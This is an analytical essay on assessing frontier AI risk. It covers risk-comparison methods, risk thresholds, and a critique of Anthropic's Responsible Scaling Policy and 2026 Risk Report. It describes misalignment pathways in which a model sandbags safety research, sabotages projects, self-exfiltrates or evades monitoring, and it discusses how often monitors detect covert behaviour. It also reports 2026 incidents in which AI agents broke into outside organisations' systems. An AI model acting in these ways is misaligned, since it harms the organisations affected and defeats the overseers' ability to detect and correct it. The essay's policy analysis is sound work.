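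The Delphi study found the same pattern among AI risks. Its experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They had past losses to guide them on cybercrime but no comparable record for misalignment or power centralisation. A ranking by mean severity lists all these risks together without showing which positions are based on data.

### The developer's own share of a risk

Saeri and colleagues asked about harm from AI anywhere in the world. A single developer also needs to know how much of that harm it would cause, so it can't copy the study's percentages into its risk register.

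The simplest measure is the difference between the risk if the developer releases a model and the risk if it doesn't, which depends on what would happen without the release. One expert in the Delphi study asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants and may die. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients wouldn't get, the formula causes fewer extra deaths than a simple count suggests.

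The measure can also assign no responsibility to any developer for a risk they create together. Suppose ten developers offer equally useful biology models and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would not reduce the risk, so each developer can claim that it contributes none, although the attack would be impossible if all ten models were withdrawn. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging the risk each developer adds over every order in which the models could have been released. The first release adds the whole risk and later releases add none. Each developer goes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is responsible for a tenth of the total.

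The simple difference is better for predicting what a decision will change, provided it includes the reactions of others, such as rivals who hurry their own releases. The Shapley value is better for dividing responsibility or deciding what each company should pay towards a shared safeguard.

A developer can account for a much larger share of one risk than of another. In the opening example, the expected deaths from loss of control are eight times those from the pandemic. The developer might account for half of the loss-of-control risk because it has the most capable model, but only a tenth of the pandemic risk because many models could help with a virus. It would then contribute 40 times as many expected deaths through loss of control as through the pandemic.

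### Separate rankings and pairwise choices

Instead of using a single scale, analysts can rank each kind of harm separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a related approach, describing six kinds of catastrophic risk, including sudden and gradual loss of control, along several dimensions to help analysts choose safeguards for each. For the opening example, three columns might look like this:

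| Risk | Expected deaths | Expected number of people living under permanent rule | Chance that humanity never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Loss of control | 8 million | 0 | 0.1% |
| Concentration of power | 20,000 | 80 million | Up to 2% |

Loss of control is at least as bad as the pandemic in every column of the table, so the developer can rank it higher without deciding how to weigh one kind of harm against another. It can't rank loss of control and concentration of power this way, because each is worse in some respect. The table shows managers which comparison needs a moral judgement. Its weakness is that it leaves that judgement open, and managers will make it anyway, perhaps without noticing, when they divide the developer's budget between the risks.

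Pairwise comparison avoids numbers by asking people which of two risks they would rather prevent. This is easier than rating 24 risks at once, but 24 risks make 276 pairs. The majority's choices may also go round in a circle. Suppose three managers rank the risks as follows:

- The first puts the pandemic above loss of control, and loss of control above concentration of power.
- The second puts loss of control above concentration of power, and concentration of power above the pandemic.
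- The third puts concentration of power above the pandemic, and the pandemic above loss of control.

Two of the three would rather prevent the pandemic than loss of control, two would rather prevent loss of control than concentration of power, and two would rather prevent concentration of power than the pandemic. No ranking of the three risks matches the majority's preference on every pair.

Pairs are more useful for finding out what people value. A facilitator can ask whether someone would rather remove a 1% chance of extinction or a 5% chance that half of humanity dies, and then vary the second probability until the person can't choose. If that happens at 10%, the person treats extinction as ten times as bad as the death of half of humanity, although it kills only twice as many people. This separates the person's moral weights from their beliefs about AI, whereas an ordinary vote on "the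 most important risk" would mix the two.

### Rankings with their assumptions attached

A team that does use one scale can report which values of its assumptions would change the ranking. In the opening example, concentration of power ranks last if life under the regime counts as less than 1.2% of a death, second if it counts as 1.2% to about 10%, and first above that. Loss of control ranks below the pandemic only if its probability is under 0.0125%, an eighth of the team's estimate. A manager who sees these figures can argue about the assumption that changes the order instead of the ranking as a whole.

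The team can also vary many assumptions at once and report how often each risk ranks in each position. A result such as "first in 40% of runs and third in 35%" is harder to present than a simple list, but it is a fairer description of what the team knows. The result still depends on which assumptions the team includes. For example, if the team leaves out the view that freedom matters more than life, concentration of power will look less important than it would to people who hold that view.

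Robust decision methods look for an action that does reasonably well under all the assumptions. Suppose the developer can afford only one of four safeguards, each costing $20 million. The table shows how much each would reduce the three risks.

| Safeguard | Pandemic | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on biology questions | 30% | 0% | 0% | 300,000 |
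| Tests for hidden goals | 0% | 5% | 0% | 400,000 |
| Protection against theft and rogue insiders | 20% | 3% | 3% | 441,000 |
| Outside oversight of internal use | 0% | 1% | 5% | 81,000 |

Protection against theft and insiders achieves at least 60% of what the best safeguard would on each of the three risks, though it isn't the best for any of them. Every other safeguard does nothing about at least one risk, or far less than the best one would. A developer that wanted to limit its worst mistake would choose protection. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

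Minimax regret ignores how likely each view is to be right, and its result depends on what the team includes. If the team added AI-written propaganda as a fourth risk, protection would lose its advantage because it has no effect on propaganda. The rule is therefore most useful when a team has a reasonable list of views but can't agree on how much weight each deserves.

### Ranking safeguards instead of risks

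A more practical approach is to use the same table to rank safeguards by how much harm they prevent per dollar. Protection prevents about 22,000 expected deaths per million dollars, tests for hidden goals 20,000, and filters 15,000. If the tests cost $10 million instead of $20 million, they would prevent 40,000 per million dollars and rank first. Funding safeguards against the largest risk first isn't always best, because a cheap safeguard against a smaller risk may prevent more harm for the same money.

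Ranking safeguards can also help two managers agree on what to buy, even if they put the risks in opposite orders. If life under the regime counts as 10% of a death, concentration of power rises from last place to roughly level with loss of control. Protection still prevents the most harm, and oversight would overtake it only if life under the regime counted as more than about 22% of a death.

After buying one safeguard, the team should recalculate how much risk each of the others would remove, because protection has already removed a fifth of the pandemic risk that the filters could have reduced. If a safeguard affects only the developer's own model, the team should count only the developer's share of each risk.

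The Delphi study can't supply such a ranking, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost. In its second scenario, which assumed pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and seven for power centralisation. The larger fall may not mean that competitive dynamics are easier to address, because each expert could imagine a different set of policies and, as Saeri and colleagues note, risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall.

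Estimates of what a safeguard achieves are often as uncertain as estimates of the risk. A team can measure how often filters on biology questions fail, but nobody knows whether tests for hidden goals would reduce the risk of losing control by 5% or by 0.5%. At 0.5%, the tests would drop from second place to last among the safeguards. A developer that always bought the safeguard with the best-documented return could spend its whole budget on filters and never reduce its largest risk. To avoid this, it can reserve part of the budget for research on the largest risks and include delaying or restricting a release among the safeguards it compares. These two options may cost far more in lost revenue than any filter, but they can work even when nobody knows how to fix the model.

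## Deciding what is acceptable, and what developers' assessments show

After comparing the risks, a developer has to decide whether to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model. To do this, it needs a limit on how much risk is acceptable, which it should set before it sees the estimates. The leading developers publish frameworks that describe their limits and what they intend to do when a model reaches one. Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, so its reasoning is the easiest to examine.

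### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the severity and likelihood of harm. For example, a developer might refuse to release any model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, such as guiding someone with a science degree through making a known virus. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities within weeks but have no such test for the number of deaths it might cause.

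Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what matters, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a developer choose a risk threshold, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should play a more direct role. They also think regulators would be the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

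An invented example shows how one kind of threshold can lead to the other. Suppose the developer's limit $L$ is the 1 in 10,000 above. Experts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack ($N$), and the model's filters fail to stop 10% of them ($f$). The most that the model may add to a group's chance of success is then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{L}{N f} = \frac{0.0001}{20 \times 0.1} = 0.00005$$

or 1 in 20,000. The experts next judge which test result would mean that much help, and the developer makes that result its capability threshold, preferably with a margin in case the test understates the model's ability. If the developer instead published the model openly, nobody would face the filters and the most it could add would fall to 1 in 200,000. A developer that copies another company's capability threshold, or keeps its own after its filters have got worse, may therefore accept far more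 risk than it intended.

The example also shows that this method needs care, because an error in the estimated number of groups moves the threshold as much as an error in the limit does. But the developer has written down the reasons for its threshold, so it knows what to recalculate when circumstances change.

A limit can be a rule instead of a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A developer could check its safeguards against a rule like this without estimating how often any of them fails.

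### A limit from nuclear power

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows a reactor to add about 1 in 2 million.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. The nuclear standard would allow an AI system to add at most a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction a year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters, the less worried group, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. This averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, or about 100 times the limit. Because the forecast covers every developer, it is not directly comparable with a standard for one plant, but even if ten developers shared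 the risk equally, each one's share would be ten times the limit.

No leading developer appears to have adopted an equivalent. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still doesn't state how much it would accept.

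The obvious reason is that no developer could show that it met such a limit when experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 30%. A limit loose enough to meet, such as 1% a year, would be very hard to defend in public. Developers also don't have to set a limit, because they mainly govern themselves. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries and found that government agencies there commonly define the acceptable level of risk, weighing it against the benefits.

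### Anthropic's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
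| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress |

"Dramatically" here means doubling the rate of progress. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, so the scale would grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't meet this test if it greatly speeds up research but other factors, such as a shortage of chips, keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives little sign of runaway acceleration. That makes sense for the danger of runaway acceleration, but AI systems could still be doing much of the research and have many chances to sabotage it.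 Anthropic therefore has to rely on the misalignment threshold to cover that risk.

When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely. A structured version of this argument, with evidence for each step, is called a safety case. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific safeguards for future models, but the company found this too rigid. It admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments.

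### When Anthropic would stop

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with less strict commitments that depend on competitors.

In two situations, Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to cut testing would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to it.

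Its reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If only the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do useful safety research. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic personally defends the change. He points out that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

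This is a fair reading of the old policy, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic has tried to limit its use of the argument. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway, it has to describe the competition, explain the benefits of continuing and get its board's approval. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

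### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic used the most capable of these, Model 2, only internally. The report deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the part on misalignment, which has the most formal argument.

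Anthropic identifies eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

- A model weakens safety research, either by quietly holding back effort or by sabotaging particular projects.
- It helps future misaligned models, by leaving hidden weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data.
- It evades control, by copying itself to outside computers or by running undetected inside Anthropic.
- It does harm elsewhere, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

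The total risk from misalignment is then the sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The first term covers misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways. The second covers any other pathway, and the third covers misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose. Anthropic divides the first term by type of misalignment and splits each type into roughly three factors. The table gives Anthropic's ratings as the LessWrong post summarises them.

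| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody intervenes | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low for this and the next factor together | See previous column | Low |

This is decomposition with words instead of numbers. Unlike a single rating, it lets readers see which parts of the assessment they disagree with. For example, Anthropic isn't very confident that it could contain a model that was secretly misaligned in many situations, so its case depends on such a model being very unlikely to exist.

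Readers could agree with every rating in the table and still reach very different estimates of the total risk when they combine them. Suppose the two "low" ratings in the first row are both probabilities, and the known misalignment certainly exists. If "low" means 1%, the chance of catastrophe through this route is 0.01%. If it means 10%, the chance is 1%, or 100 times higher.

### One claim that supports many others

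The most important claim in the argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. In several later claims, Anthropic concludes that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent because it hasn't seen any.

The strength of this reasoning depends on how likely Anthropic would be to notice severe misalignment. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned. If monitoring would detect the problem 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.5%. If the model can hide its behaviour and monitoring would detect the problem only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 3.6%. A mistake about the model's covert capabilities could therefore cause errors across this evidence, just as sandbagging could across test scores.

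Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of them where monitoring could detect them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But attempts by the same model are likely to resemble each other, so a monitor that misses the first may well miss all 20. The argument also works only for harm that staff can reverse after the first detection, and Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately.

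Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the risk from unlisted pathways is low. The LessWrong post calls this unsatisfying. Its author understands the argument to be that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find. The experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed that people who build a fault tree are poor at noticing its missing branches, so effort alone is weak evidence that the list is complete. A better test would be to compare the eight pathways with a list an outside team had written independently.

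### From "very low" to "low"

In Anthropic's pilot report on the models in use in the summer of 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave its model Opus 4.6 a similar rating in February 2026, but in August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what its models could do.

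A reader still can't tell how much the risk rose, because going from "very low" to "low" could mean a doubling or a hundredfold increase. Research on verbal probabilities suggests that different people will assume very different increases. The Responsible Scaling Policy also doesn't attach any action to either term, so the change didn't by itself require a new safeguard.

It also matters whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic learned that they had been more dangerous all along, which would mean the February rating was too low. A developer could answer both questions briefly, for example by writing that it now puts the risk at 0.1% to 2% a year, up from 0.02% to 0.5%, and that about half of the increase corrects an earlier mistake. Those numbers would be rough guesses, as verbal ratings already are.

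Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's "low" rating, because his estimate covers all developers' models over the next ten years, while the rating covers only Anthropic's own models on one date. If each of 20 reports over a decade described a separate 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.5%. A company could therefore rate its models "low" every time even if the total risk over the decade was very high, which is a good reason to estimate the cumulative risk as well.

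### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than it publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

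When METR and an internal team reviewed the 2025 pilot report, both accepted its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. A poorly argued conclusion can still be right, but people reading a developer's published rating can't inspect the models themselves, so without sound reasoning they have only the company's opinion to rely on.

Some mistakes are factual. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and three days later corrected a passage about attempts to defeat its monitoring system. The original passage could have given the impression that Anthropic had tried to defeat the whole system, but it had tested only one key component.

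A more serious problem came to light in August. Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The extra risk may have been small, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic presumably knows who they are. But the February 2026 Risk Report came out during this period. Tests of the model or the filters could not have revealed the gap, because the filters may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on. Finding it required someone to check where the filters were running, which is the sort of task that a bow tie diagram assigns to a named person.

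Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz became moderately more positive about the company, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. This is a sensible way to read such reports, because if readers punish every admission, other developers will publish less.

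### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield. They say a good plan avoids the mines that people can detect, improves the detectors, and allows for mines that nobody can detect yet. They found that most frameworks attempted the first, a few made some progress on the second, and almost none dealt with the third.

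They also inserted "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind wrote about models that pose a risk of severe harm. This makes the sentence less reassuring, because a test gives a lower limit on what a model can do, and the company may have missed something. By their standard, a framework should point to a process that produces probabilities for known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards, and none of the five frameworks did.

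Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would just call the numbers wrong. They answer that this is largely the point, because others can correct a number they can see. They add that NASA often publishes estimates of catastrophic failure, along with the levels of risk at which it would stop. NASA's numbers deserve more trust because it has more test data than any AI developer has for extinction, but people could still use rough numbers from developers to see where they disagree.

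The three authors already think superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They expect honest estimates to show that developers should stop, so they have little to lose by asking for them. Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Its Risk Reports now give an overall assessment, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and include a term for unlisted pathways, though they still describe that term as "low" without defining the word.

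Companies may also give different accounts to different readers. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic described its alignment assessments in August as robust against evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). But in its share prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, it warned investors that this awareness was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company has legal reasons to mention every danger in a prospectus, whereas in a Risk Report it has to justify carrying on, so both documents are needed to judge what Anthropic believes.

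### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose what to track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could already do, and if the harm would be too fast to stop or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) traces how OpenAI has classified persuasion, the danger that AI could change what many people believe. Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked categories in December 2023. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and said it would deal with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. In May 2026, in response to laws in California and the European Union, the company published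 another document that included "harmful manipulation" in its list. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime; the difference was that regulators now influenced the list.

Google DeepMind sets its capability thresholds by starting from possible disasters. According to Collman and colleagues, its February 2025 framework identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines the thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body has accepted a safety case. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Starting from disasters is closer to scenario analysis than OpenAI's list of criteria is, but it can't produce a threshold for a path nobody foresees.

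### Orphan risks

Maynard uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers, such as persuasion, that matter to society but drop out of the frameworks companies write for themselves. He identifies four filters in documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. A risk is more likely to stay on a company's list if the company can measure it, if it is severe enough, if somebody can audit what the company does about it, and if managing it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage.

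The filters are reasonable, because a team can't act on a threshold it can't measure, and a developer whose framework covers 50 risks might handle them all badly. But the filters have little to do with how likely a risk is to end in an existential catastrophe. Suppose a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country by manipulating elections and officials. The takeover might kill almost nobody and leave the economy intact, so it could fall below OpenAI's severity limit even if the regime never ended.

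Leaving out a risk such as persuasion can also weaken a developer's claim that its list of risks is complete. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk, but the policy left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer can leave out a risk because it is small, but not because it is poorly understood.

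Competition between developers is probably the most important risk without an owner. The 272 experts in the Delphi study rated it as severe as dangerous capabilities and weapons. Anthropic's policy discusses competition at length as a reason the company can't bind itself, but sets no threshold for it. A developer can't test its model for competition, but it could add competition to its risk register and assign an owner to negotiate shared limits and to report when the company shortens its own testing because of a rival.

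### Techniques in use and techniques missing

Anthropic's policy and its August report use some of the methods in earlier sections and leave out others.

| Method | Anthropic's practice |
|---|---|
| List of risks | Three threat models, with eight pathways for misalignment |
| Decomposition | Nested claims, mostly with ratings in words |
| Allowance for missing scenarios | A separate term, rated low |
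| Expert elicitation | The policy asks for comments on a draft, but not for independent estimates |
| Systematic search for hazards, such as STPA | The policy doesn't require one |
| Comparison of different risks | An overall assessment, with no set method |
| Regular review | A report every three to six months, including a look back at earlier decisions |

Independent estimates would probably be the most useful addition, because people who comment on a draft have already seen its conclusion. Anthropic could ask ten employees and ten outsiders to estimate the main factors before reading the draft, then publish the range of their estimates. This would take a few days, far less time than building a quantitative model like SaferAI's, and would show whether everyone meant roughly the same thing by "low".

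### Had anyone foreseen the 2026 breaches?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into the systems of outside organisations, in some cases during tests. Koessler and Schuett had warned in 2023 that a dangerous model could do harm during its own evaluation, and had recommended assessing the risks before testing began.

The published threat models fitted the events less well. In April 2026 Anthropic described a model that misuses its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, but the breaches hit organisations that had given the agents no access. The nearest of Anthropic's eight pathways are a model copying itself to outside computers and a model undermining other AI developers. Neither covers an agent that breaks into an unrelated company while trying to complete its task.

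This doesn't prove that the list was wrong, because Anthropic wrote it for catastrophes and the breaches weren't catastrophic. But an agent ignoring the limits of a test is a plausible first step towards something worse. A fishbone exercise on "our model harms an outsider during a test" would have given a team a reason to check whether the test environments were really closed.

The breaches changed the rating and Anthropic's confidence in it more than they changed the list. Part of Anthropic's case was that severe misalignment wouldn't appear in a model unless somebody deliberately trained it in. According to the LessWrong post, the attack on Hugging Face has made Anthropic less sure of this. But in August, Anthropic described the basic threat in the same words as in April. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security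 Institute, so the August rating didn't reflect everything they might show.

In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident, and complained that it hadn't fully answered. If nobody had, Anthropic needs better ways of finding risks, but if somebody had, the risk was already identified and the failure was that no one acted on it.

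According to the letter, Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. If each incident came from a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000, and a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents. The rate may be quite different in ordinary use, since a faulty test environment can make a breach more likely. But a developer now has at least one observed frequency to use in an event tree.

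### Who assesses, who challenges and who can stop a launch

Someone who has spent a year working on a model and wants it released shouldn't be the only judge of its safety. A developer therefore needs some people to assess the model, others to check the assessment for mistakes, and someone with the power to delay the model's release. Anthropic divides these roles as follows.

| Role | Who has it at Anthropic |
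|---|---|
| Making the assessment | The company's own experts |
| Challenging it from inside | Staff who comment on the draft. At least 200 employees receive the full final report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously |
| Challenging it from outside | Reviewers without a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff |
| Deciding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy |
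| Giving further approval | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but only if comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision |

The internal part is fairly strong. With 200 readers, an awkward finding is hard to hide, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

Outside review is weaker. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report omits information a safety researcher would need, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. They receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already be using the model when they object. Anthropic says it wants outside review to happen before the board's, which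 would be an improvement. A separate yearly check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

The chief executive usually has the final say and is also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Under that pressure, a chief executive may need very strong evidence before delaying a launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves such decisions, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

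A developer could fix this by letting a safety officer delay a launch for a fixed period, say 30 days, without anyone else's approval, and requiring the board to give written reasons if it overrules the officer. The officer should report to the board, and the officer's pay shouldn't depend on sales. Outside reviewers should have the full report from the start and enough access to repeat some of the tests, and they should finish within those 30 days.

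The company must also be able to afford the delay. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training. Collman and colleagues found that a later version dropped this promise, and that no other framework they reviewed had ever contained one.
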